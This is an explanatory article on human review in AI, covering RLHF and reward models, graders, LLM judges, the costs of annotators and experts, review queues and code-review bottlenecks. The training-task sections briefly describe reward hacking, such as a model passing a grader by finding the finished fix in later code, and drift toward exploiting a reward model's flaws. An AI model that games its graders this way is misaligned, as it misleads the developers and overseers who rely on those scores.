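# The costs, delays and errors of human review in AI

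## Where people take part in building and running AI

Human-in-the-loop means that a person supplies, checks or approves something before developers train an AI system further or before its output takes effect. The person may be a paid worker choosing the better of two chatbot answers, a radiologist confirming a bleed that software has marked on a brain scan, or a programmer clicking "allow" before a coding tool deletes a file. Modern AI assistants depend on a good deal of this work, both in development and in use.

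The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat runs a simple loop in which a sensor reads the temperature, the reading turns the heater on or off, and the change in the room's temperature alters the next reading. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces an early engineering diagram that extends such a loop to include a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe three traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses become training material. Someone who uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, may fill all three roles in one sitting.

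### Approval before an action, monitoring afterwards

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two human roles by whether the process can produce its output without the person. If it cannot, the person is "in the loop", a role they compare to a gate. If the output goes ahead by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is "on the loop", a role they compare to a switch.

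Suppose a shop uses software to decide on refunds. A clerk who must approve each refund before any money leaves is in the loop. A clerk who has ten minutes to stop each refund before it goes out automatically is on the loop. Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind, although an influential scale of automation places the two designs at adjacent levels, five and six, as if they differed only slightly in degree. The difference matters when the clerk is away, because refunds that need approval pile up, while those that go out unless vetoed are sent without review.

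Monitoring also varies in its timing. A person watching live can stop a decision before it takes effect, and so can a reviewer who clears a whole day's decisions in one batch before release. Someone who reads the logs once a week can only change later decisions, by adjusting or retraining the system. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats the period before an output takes effect as the point where oversight can matter most. A manager may also set limits in advance, such as a ceiling on the size of a refund, and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. One person may have several roles in the same system. The driver of an automated car, for example, might have to confirm every lane change, be free to override the route, and be unable to stop emergency braking in time.

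Two other common labels are "out of the loop" and "human-in-command". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a person as out of the loop when the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. The European Commission's page on ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists "human-in-command", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains as people determining what the system does at a high level. None of these terms implies that the person does the job well. In Baum and Laux's scheme, a sign-off given without thought is still a gate, and they add that a person needs information, ability and authority as well as the right position.

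### Labels and example answers

Baum and Laux deal with systems in operation, but people are involved much earlier. A general assistant, for example, is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) that answers questions, writes code and can work on a user's computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of such a system into stages. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train a model on it, refine the model in post-training, combine it with other software, release it, and then monitor and update it. These stages overlap. Pre-training mainly uses data and computing power. Human labour is concentrated in data preparation and post-training, although artificial training data has begun to reduce the labour needed for post-training.

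Labelling is the simplest of the jobs. An annotator is someone a developer pays to label data, compare answers or grade outputs. When labelling, the annotator assigns each item a category, such as "abusive" or "harmless" for a passage, or "tumour" or "healthy tissue" for an image. Developers can train a model directly on the labels. They can also use them to train a filter to sort far more material than people could read.

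After pre-training, the assistant can continue a piece of text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks, so people write examples of what it should do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, from which most later assistants descend in some form. The team hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote prompts (the text a user gives to a model), some for arbitrary tasks and some based on uses customers had requested, and the answers a good assistant would give. Their prompts and others from customers formed a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate the answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

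Writing answers is slow, and many requests have no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give tone, politeness and safety as examples. They also observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is the main practical reason for the next step.

### How comparisons become behaviour

In a preference comparison, a person judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer, but nobody can tell from that choice alone whether the reason was the correct name, the caution or the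 fuller reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a simple comparison may also hide how strong the preference was. Annotators can rank several answers at once, as those working for Ouyang and colleagues did, and a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will rate highly. They often start from an existing language model, remove its final layer, and put in its place one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

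P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a chance of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the gap between rewards, adding ten to every reward would not change these probabilities, and a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

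The assistant then produces answers to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and an assistant trained hard enough against it will drift towards answers that score well because of the model's flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant departs from its earlier, fine-tuned version:

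quantity to maximise = average reward − τ × distance from the earlier version

The number τ sets how strongly the penalty holds the assistant back.

Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank answers for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the final step on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model in place of the annotators. This makes RLHF affordable, but if the reward model reproduces a mistake in the annotators' rankings, that mistake can affect the scores of answers no annotator ever read. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in commercial systems as an ongoing process in which developers update the comparisons, the test prompts and the reward model.

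### Tasks, graders and LLM judges

For mathematics or code, a developer can often check whether an answer is right instead of asking which of two answers looks better. Much recent training works this way. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI developers and at companies that sell training tasks. They describe a task as a prompt plus a grader, which scores the model's attempt. In one kind of task, the model has to fix a bug in a codebase, and the grader runs a set of tests. In another, the model has to build a summary table in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

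People still take part in this process, but their work has shifted to preparing and checking tasks. Someone has to write the task and prepare the solution that the grader checks against. A second person may try to solve the task without seeing that solution, to establish that it is possible. Someone also has to check whether the task allows what engineers call reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job, for example by finding the finished fix in a later version of the code. The task must also be of suitable difficulty, because the training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. An expert may spend hours on a single task, and the grader then scores a great many attempts without further help, so an error in the grader affects all of them.

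Many tasks, such as writing a clear report or a tactful reply to an upset customer, have no test that a computer can run, and assessing the results takes something like judgement. For these tasks, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the practice broadly, as the use of language models as evaluators for complex tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge may score one answer, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and accuracy, pick the better of two answers, or score an answer against a reference, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable. Developers can use the judge's choices between pairs of answers in place of human comparisons when they train a reward model. A person usually still decides what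 the judge should look for and writes it down as a rubric.

### Testing, release and use

People test an AI assistant before its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work it pays crowd workers to do. In adversarial testing, a person deliberately tries to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and also used outside testers, whose findings informed its decision to launch.

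Human ratings can be used to evaluate a model as well as to train it. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators rate the finished model's answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. A model trained to please certain people might score well when the same people rate it, so the researchers also brought in annotators who had produced none of the training data. This addresses the particular tastes of the original group, but not any taste that both groups share.

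Once the assistant is in use, reviewers check its output or its proposed actions. Often the reviewer is the user. Developers build agents to ask for approval as they work, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that this blurs the distinction between the person who wants the task done and the person responsible for overseeing it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* recommends having a person check irreversible steps but not routine ones.

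In an organisation, several people may share the roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report. A system designer watches across many patients for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. A compliance officer orders retraining when patient reports show that the system falls short of its obligations. Only the radiologist can correct the current report. Developers can also use corrections, approvals and complaints from this stage to train the next version.

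### Why people are there

People take part in building AI partly because some goals have no definition apart from human judgement. Nobody has a formula for a polite refusal or a helpful summary, so the only available standard is what people accept as one. That standard depends on which people are asked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

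Human review also serves accountability. Tate and Yang note in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that the law treats generative AI tools as property, which cannot hold rights or incur duties, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. This is usually the organisation that uses the tool, though a vendor or a supplier of faulty data may share responsibility. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, also require human oversight of high-risk systems. Employers therefore expect a reviewer to check and approve outputs, decide ambiguous cases and give final endorsement. Accountability would be a reason to have a reviewer even if the reviewer never improved an output, which makes it weak as a safeguard. The EDPS warns organisations not to use a person in the process to deflect responsibility for what the system does.

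Another reason to involve people is the hope that they will catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot test an agent on every sequence of actions it might take. Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo, so someone has to judge them as they happen. Gaube and colleagues distinguish increasingly demanding versions of this hope. The least demanding is that a person will take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is that a person will detect a wrong output and override it. The most demanding is that person and system together will do better than either would alone, which requires the reviewer to correct the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Unlike the argument from accountability, this argument depends on how well people perform.

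### Money, speed and error

Each of these jobs has a cost per judgement, a number of judgements per hour and an error rate, and the three are linked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer costs an employer $40 an hour and checks 20 cases in that time. Each judgement then costs $2, and a reviewer who gets one case in twenty wrong makes one error an hour on average. Checking twice as fast halves the cost per judgement but probably raises the error rate. Having three people judge every case and taking the majority view triples the cost to $6 per case and cuts the number of cases the same staff can settle to a third. It reduces errors only to the extent that the three people don't make the same mistakes.

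A judgement can mean a few seconds spent on a label at one stage and hours spent on a training task at another, so prices and speeds are comparable only for similar work. Reviewers can let a wrong output through, or they can change a correct output into a wrong one, an error called a false override. A count of the mistakes that reviewers catch includes neither kind of error.

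## What human labels and expert time cost

Dividing an hourly wage by the number of judgements made in an hour gives only part of what a judgement costs. Someone also has to find the annotators, test and train them, write their instructions, check their work and, usually, pay a platform or vendor. For a batch of work, the price is roughly:

price per item = (judgements per item × minutes per judgement ÷ 60 × hourly pay + checking) ÷ (1 − vendor's share of the bill) + set-up cost ÷ number of items

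Set-up means recruiting, training and writing instructions. A larger batch spreads that cost more thinly, whereas the other costs grow with every item.

### A simple label

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected labels for a program that detects hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six annotators from the crowdwork platform Prolific judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The team paid them £9 an hour, which came to £18 for a qualification test, £54 for a pilot and £162 for the main round. Prolific's fee added £77.92, a third of the annotators' pay. The total came to $416 for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each.

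The comments behind that average took very different amounts of work. All six annotators labelled each of the 250 comments in the test and the pilot. In the main round, three people labelled each of 950 comments and one person labelled each of the other 3,800. The annotators therefore made 8,150 judgements, at about 5 cents each. If the fee is divided in proportion to pay, a pilot comment cost about 48 cents and a main-round comment with a single label cost a little over 4 cents. The main round was cheap partly because it was fast. The team paid for 18 hours of work in that round, less than ten seconds per judgement.

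The $416 also excludes the cost of designing the task, which Hakimi and colleagues had to do twice because annotators agreed poorly in an early trial with one overall question. They recruited eight people and kept six after the test. The £18 equals the pay of six people for 20 minutes, so the total apparently omits anything the other two earned.

### An expert grade

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, studied whether chatbots that offer mental-health support leave users to reflect and decide for themselves. Five language models wrote 42,230 replies to messages from counselling conversations. The reviewers were graduate students in clinical psychology. For each reply, a reviewer scored ten features, answered five yes-or-no questions and highlighted the passages that justified the scores. The team itemised what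 the human work cost:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 |
| Training reviewers, reliability workshops | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main grading (4,924 judgements) | 163 | $6,528 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 |

Each judgement in the main grading took about two minutes and cost $1.33. The average cost is just under $2 when set-up and another 400 judgements from calibration are included. Set-up added about 81 cents to each judgement in the main phase. It would have added about 8 cents in a batch ten times as large, if the reviewers needed no further training.

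Badawi and colleagues say the main bottleneck in this kind of testing is human evaluation, not running the models. A rough cost estimate supports this. The team limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments by which developers price model use, so the replies contain at most 86 million tokens. At the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4's output in 2025, they would cost at most about $1,300, plus a charge for the text the models read. The reviewers graded only 4,100 of the replies, and grading every reply once at the same rate would have cost about $56,000.

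The cost of grading machine translation depends heavily on who does the grading. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) gives the cost of grading 10,000 translated segments once as about $48,920 with professional experts, $6,500 with less specialised assessors and about $75 with the language model GPT-5.4. The human figures are based on the total time graders took. An estimate based on the typical time per segment could be too low, since it would miss the few segments that take very long. Graders must be native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language, so much of the recruiting and screening has to be repeated for each language pair.

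### Hourly rates and the vendor's share

Many experts who train and test AI systems work through vendors. Mercor, one of the largest, advertised an average rate of $90 an hour in late 2026 and payouts of more than $4 million a day, which implies roughly 44,000 paid hours daily. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website listed an average of $86 an hour and payouts of about $2 million a day, so hourly pay rose only slightly while the volume of work about doubled. A Financial Times profile by Bethan Staton put the average at $95 and the top rate for radiologists at $375, according to a summary on Ben's Bites.

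On 5 December 2026, the job site AITraining.jobs gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Some specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites up to $500 an hour for labels from expert oncologists, and a February 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives is titled *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*

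There is also no single market price for an expert. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 an hour at the vendor Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of that gap must come from differences between the jobs, because the category is broad, but a budget that assumes a single expert rate could still be several times too high or too low.

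The client pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors' pay makes up 60 to 70 per cent of Mercor's gross revenue. On that estimate, the client pays between $129 and $150 for an hour of work that earns the expert $90.

Large tests need thousands of hours of expert time. *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of AI on professional work, covers 44 occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that building and checking GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000. It assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, paid at each occupation's average wage, which comes to about 12,000 hours at roughly $42 an hour. The 109 minutes is the average time people took to grade a model's output, so the estimate assumes that checking a task takes as long. The paper, which presents a cheaper way to build such tests,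 reports low to medium confidence in the figure and considers it a lower bound. At Mercor's average rate, the same hours would cost about $1.1 million before the vendor's share.

### People as the yardstick

Some tests require people to do the tasks as well as grade them. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person takes, so it has to pay skilled people to do the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with bonuses for success and speed, and recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts, or one in every 1.6, after dropping failures, attempts on tasks outside the study and those with problems such as the use of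 banned AI tools.

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Rein, one of the researchers, guessed that these attempts had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. That is plausible, since the whole project used 2,529 hours of human attempts, which would cost $126,000 to $253,000 at $50 to $100 an hour. Rein added that creating the tasks cost more than the attempts, and that the method becomes expensive once tasks take weeks or months. For example, a 160-hour attempt at $90 an hour costs $14,400. If METR again needed 1.6 attempts per usable result, a single measurement would cost about $23,000. The cost could be higher, because people probably fail more often at longer tasks.

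Experts may need to be paid for preparation as well as for the task itself. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, paid 24 researchers to spend 4 to 16 hours each reading and writing about the field before they started, a total of between 96 and 384 hours. At least two experts then attempted each task, and only the best attempt set the human standard.

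### Costs that annotators bear

Annotators bear some costs that don't appear on invoices, including low pay. A December 2026 listing on AITraining.jobs, *Data Annotator at micro1, $6–$10/hr*, was open to applicants in most countries. Hakimi and colleagues paid £9 an hour (about $12), which Prolific calls a "good rate".

Better-paid work can still be insecure. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. Applicants must supply a recent enough Mac, work as independent contractors and accept that the project may end early. A worker in the middle of both ranges earns $825 a week until the project ends, but an average hourly rate doesn't reflect any unpaid gap before the next one. Fortune reports that Mercor's projects last weeks or months, so gaps are likely for anyone who relies on the work.

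The material can also be distressing. Hakimi and colleagues had each annotator check many hundreds of comments for hostility to immigrants, and they list protecting workers from psychological harm as one advantage of machine labelling. The reviewers for Badawi and colleagues read conversations about sexual abuse, depression and suicidal thoughts, and marked any content in the replies that suggested a risk of harm. Neither team's cost breakdown lists psychological support.

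### What a training task costs

Simple comparisons used to be cheap. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) lists earlier prices of $0.67 for a human preference comparison and $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example. At $0.67, one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model would cost about $22,000. The same money now buys between 11 and 110 of the automatically graded tasks that developers increasingly train on.

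Barber and Denain consulted 18 people, several of whom agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task. One had heard of $20,000, a rare price for especially complex software tasks. If a client pays $129 to $150 for an expert's hour, $200 buys about an hour and a half and $2,000 about 14 hours. That time has to cover writing the task, preparing a solution, perhaps a second person's attempt, and checks for reward hacking. At the lower price, there is little time for anyone but the task's author unless the vendor uses lower-paid people.

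The simulated software in which the model works, called the environment, costs extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, those prices add $100 and $1,500 per task, respectively. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much as one that shares the material with competitors. Once a model solves a task about 70 per cent of the time, the developer may replace it with a harder one.

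### Why checking is harder to buy than expertise

Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble managing experts and controlling the quality of their work than finding them. Mercor advertises a pool of more than five million people, and screening for its generalist job starts with a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer, followed by a short paid assessment.

Paying experts by the hour does not guarantee that they do their own thinking. One researcher at a newer AI company asked how to make sure that contractors are not "just using LLMs". A supervisor may not be able to tell whether a contractor who wrote a polished task drew on professional experience or on a chatbot. If it was a chatbot, the client has paid an expert's rate for something it could have produced itself.

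Other faults, such as reward hacking, appear only when a model attempts the task. One founder described many rounds of revision to prevent reward hacking. Difficulty is also hard to judge in advance, because it depends on the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts, or once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, someone has to check that the task is possible.

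The people who check this work need to know the subject, understand what current models can do and keep a changing group of contractors motivated. Each additional contractor adds to their work. One founder said the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. Founders have a commercial reason to describe good tasks as scarce, but researchers who work for the buyers made much the same complaint.

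### When a cheap task wastes computing power

A faulty task costs more than its purchase price, because the developer spends computing power on it before, or without ever, discovering the fault. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put a number on this ("RL" is reinforcement learning). They run Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks. They estimated that a model would soon produce about 500,000 tokens in one attempt at a task, up from around 100,000 at the time. They assumed 64 attempts per training run, as for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They also assumed that a developer would use each task in five training runs:

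500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

Some argue that a developer that will spend $2,400 on computing for each task gains little by spending only $100 on making the task. A task that is too easy, too hard or open to reward hacking uses as much computing as a sound one.

A hypothetical example shows when the argument for expensive tasks holds. Suppose that half of all $100 tasks and 90% of $1,000 tasks are usable, and that the developer spends $2,400 on computing for every task, usable or not. Each usable task then costs $5,000 in total if the developer buys $100 tasks, and about $3,780 if it buys $1,000 tasks. If computing costs only $480 per task, which is the same method's estimate for attempts of 100,000 tokens, the totals are $1,160 and about $1,640, so the $100 tasks are cheaper overall.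 The totals are equal when computing costs a little over $1,000 per task. The case for expensive tasks therefore depends on long attempts, and on faults that the developer can't find before training.

Running a model on each task a few times first to find and discard bad tasks works poorly when the tasks are hard. If a model solves a sound task in 2.5 per cent of attempts, eight attempts have only about an 18 per cent chance of producing a success. Making 64 attempts raises the chance to about 80 per cent but costs $480 on Mechanize's numbers. The same money pays for more than three hours of an expert's time at the client's rate, so having a second person solve the task may be the cheaper check.

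The $2,400 figure is uncertain. The $15 is what xAI charged customers, and it measures the developer's loss only if the developer could have sold that computing power instead. Erdil and colleagues extrapolated the length of attempts from one year's growth and assumed five runs, which they considered conservative. Their conclusion also favours the labour-intensive tasks that Mechanize sells, and the article ends with an advertisement for engineers to build them. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. In later interviews, Barber and Denain still found prices mostly at or below $2,000.

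### Whether human work is the bottleneck

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck for AI progress, but companies spend far more on computing. They cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the year from September 2025. That is roughly 5 per cent of the approximately $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. This compares spending discussed at one company with projected spending at another, and Anthropic is the smaller company, but the gap is too large for these differences to change which cost is bigger.

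An input can take a small share of the budget and still hold back everything else if extra money does not readily buy more of it. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Mechanize's estimate implies that those tasks would use about $1.2 billion of computing power, so a developer with $19 billion to spend could afford to train on many more. The developer may not buy more because vendors cannot supply enough sound tasks, as the founders say, or because additional tasks would improve the model too little. The spending figures fit both explanations, but the interviews better support a shortage of sound tasks. "Bottleneck" therefore fairly describes quality control at the large developers, though not their spending on labour.

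Human review can be expensive for a small research team. Badawi and colleagues probably spent several times more on human judgement than on generating their models' replies, even though their reviewers graded fewer than one reply in ten.

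## How review capacity limits speed and volume

Finished work often waits for review, and paying for more review does not make it immediate. Reviewers can work only so many hours a day, while an AI system can produce work at any hour and much faster than they can check it.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer clears 10 items an hour on average. If 8 arrive in an average hour, the reviewer can keep up, but items still wait, because several sometimes arrive together and some take longer than others. The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review:

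average hours = 1 / (items cleared per hour − items arriving per hour)

At 8 arrivals an hour, an item takes half an hour on average, including six minutes of review. At 9.5 arrivals it takes two hours, so 19 per cent more work makes each item take four times as long. At 10 arrivals the queue has no stable length, because the reviewer has no spare time to clear a backlog that builds up by chance. At 12 arrivals the queue grows by about 16 items in an eight-hour day.

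The model assumes that one reviewer takes items in order, that items arrive at random around a steady average, and that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that no item leaves the queue unreviewed and that the queue has had time to settle. Real queues differ from this model. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review would be 18 minutes at 8 arrivals an hour and 63 minutes at 9.5. If work came in bursts, as when a developer starts several agents at once, items would wait longer. In all these cases, delay climbs steeply as the reviewer approaches full capacity.

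Adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue would cut the average turnaround at 9.5 arrivals an hour from two hours to under eight minutes. Each reviewer would then be busy less than half the time. Fast review therefore needs spare capacity, which a manager who counts only the cost per judgement would see as waste.

### How much a faster draft helps

Even without a queue, review limits the gain from faster drafting. If a person takes 4 hours to draft a document and a colleague takes 1 hour to review it, the whole job takes 5 hours. Drafting ten times as fast brings the total down to 1.4 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. An instant draft would still need an hour of review, so the job can never become more than 5 times as fast. Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law:

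overall speed-up = (drafting + review) / (drafting ÷ drafting speed-up + review)

Hiring more reviewers raises this limit only if they can divide one document between them. The limit falls as reviews get longer. If the AI's draft took an hour and a half to check, the tenfold gain in drafting speed would make the whole job only 2.6 times as fast. Waiting for review also lowers the limit. If every draft also spends two hours in a queue, the tenfold gain shortens the job from 7 hours to 3.4, assuming faster drafting does not lengthen the queue.

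### When AI with review is cheaper

Reviewers also reject some drafts, and then someone has to do the work again. Let h be the cost of a person doing the task, m the cost of running the model and r the cost of reviewing its output. Let p be the share of outputs that the reviewer accepts. If a person redoes every rejected task from scratch, the average cost of using AI is:

m + r + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h only if p is greater than (m + r) / h. The same condition holds if m, r and h are measured in hours instead of money.

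*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. Across 220 tasks, experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at the median wages for their occupations. Reviewing a model's output took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86. The paper's ratios imply that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents per task. Reviewers would therefore have to accept more than 24 per cent of its outputs for AI to save money, and more than 28 per cent for it to save time. Review accounts for nearly all of the money threshold, which would fall by only a fifth of a percentage point if the model were free.

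The paper treats an output as acceptable if an expert grader preferred it to a human professional's work. Under that rule, the speed of each model relative to an unaided expert was:

| Model | Outputs preferred | Model alone | One attempt, then a person | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
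| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its outputs 90 times as fast as the experts, but after review and rework the average task took about 360 minutes instead of 404. GPT-4o fell below the threshold and made the work slower. The last column assumes that the reviewer keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. Each attempt takes another m + r and has the same chance p of success, so repeated attempts save time only above the same threshold. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the models, since a person would improve the instructions after a failure and review the next attempt faster.

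These models date from 2025 or earlier, and better models' work passes review more often. But with each review taking 109 minutes, GPT-5's speed-up would be only about 3.6x even if reviewers accepted everything.

The standard for acceptance matters as much as the model. When other experts examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to human work, they rated only about 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic, which is at most 18 per cent of all GPT-5 outputs. If reviewers had accepted every other output, the average task would have taken about 185 minutes, less than half the time the expert took.

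The estimates have other weaknesses. The 109-minute figure comes from graders who ranked pieces of work against each other, which may take longer than approving one. The comparison also omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes and any review of the human professional's work, which many employers would require.

A later study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), timed experts who actually used AI on the same 220 tasks, counting the time they spent on prompting, waiting, review and correction. Experts with AI needed about 23 per cent less time on average, when the researchers weighted occupations by their place in the US economy. They were therefore about 1.3 times as fast, which is within the range that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.

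### What happened to code review

Software companies have the best records of review under pressure. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

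A full-time reviewer who was already busy more than half the time could not absorb such an increase. These reviewers were developers with other work, so they could have spent more hours on review, but they mostly seem to have spent less time on each change. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Because volume had tripled, the number with such a comment still rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many without comment. The capacity for careful review apparently grew because there were more reviewers, with hardly any increase per reviewer as the workload rose.

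Automatic review covered much of the difference. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. On those figures, the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold.

Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for size. This comparison excludes any slowdown that affected all changes in a month, so it understates the effect of a growing queue. The reason for the gap is unclear. He and colleagues found no extra rounds of review, but Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

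This was one company with no limit on its AI spending, but reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Keeping up with reviews had become harder, according to 56 per cent of them, while 22 per cent said it had become easier. Sixty per cent said that overly large code changes had become more common, and 13 per cent said they had become less common. Only about 9 per cent of those invited took part, so developers with a grievance may be over-represented.

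Most of these developers thought AI had made their own reviewing faster and better, but those who used it for review had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not. This may be because people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3 per cent of developers who often used generative AI said it had not reduced the time they spent on code review.

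In open-source projects, a few experienced people, often volunteers, review contributions from anyone. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares core contributors with others after the launch of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. The core group's reviews rose by about 6 per cent relative to the others', and their own code submissions fell by about 30 per cent. (The paper gives the fall as 42.9 per cent, but its regression coefficient implies 30.)

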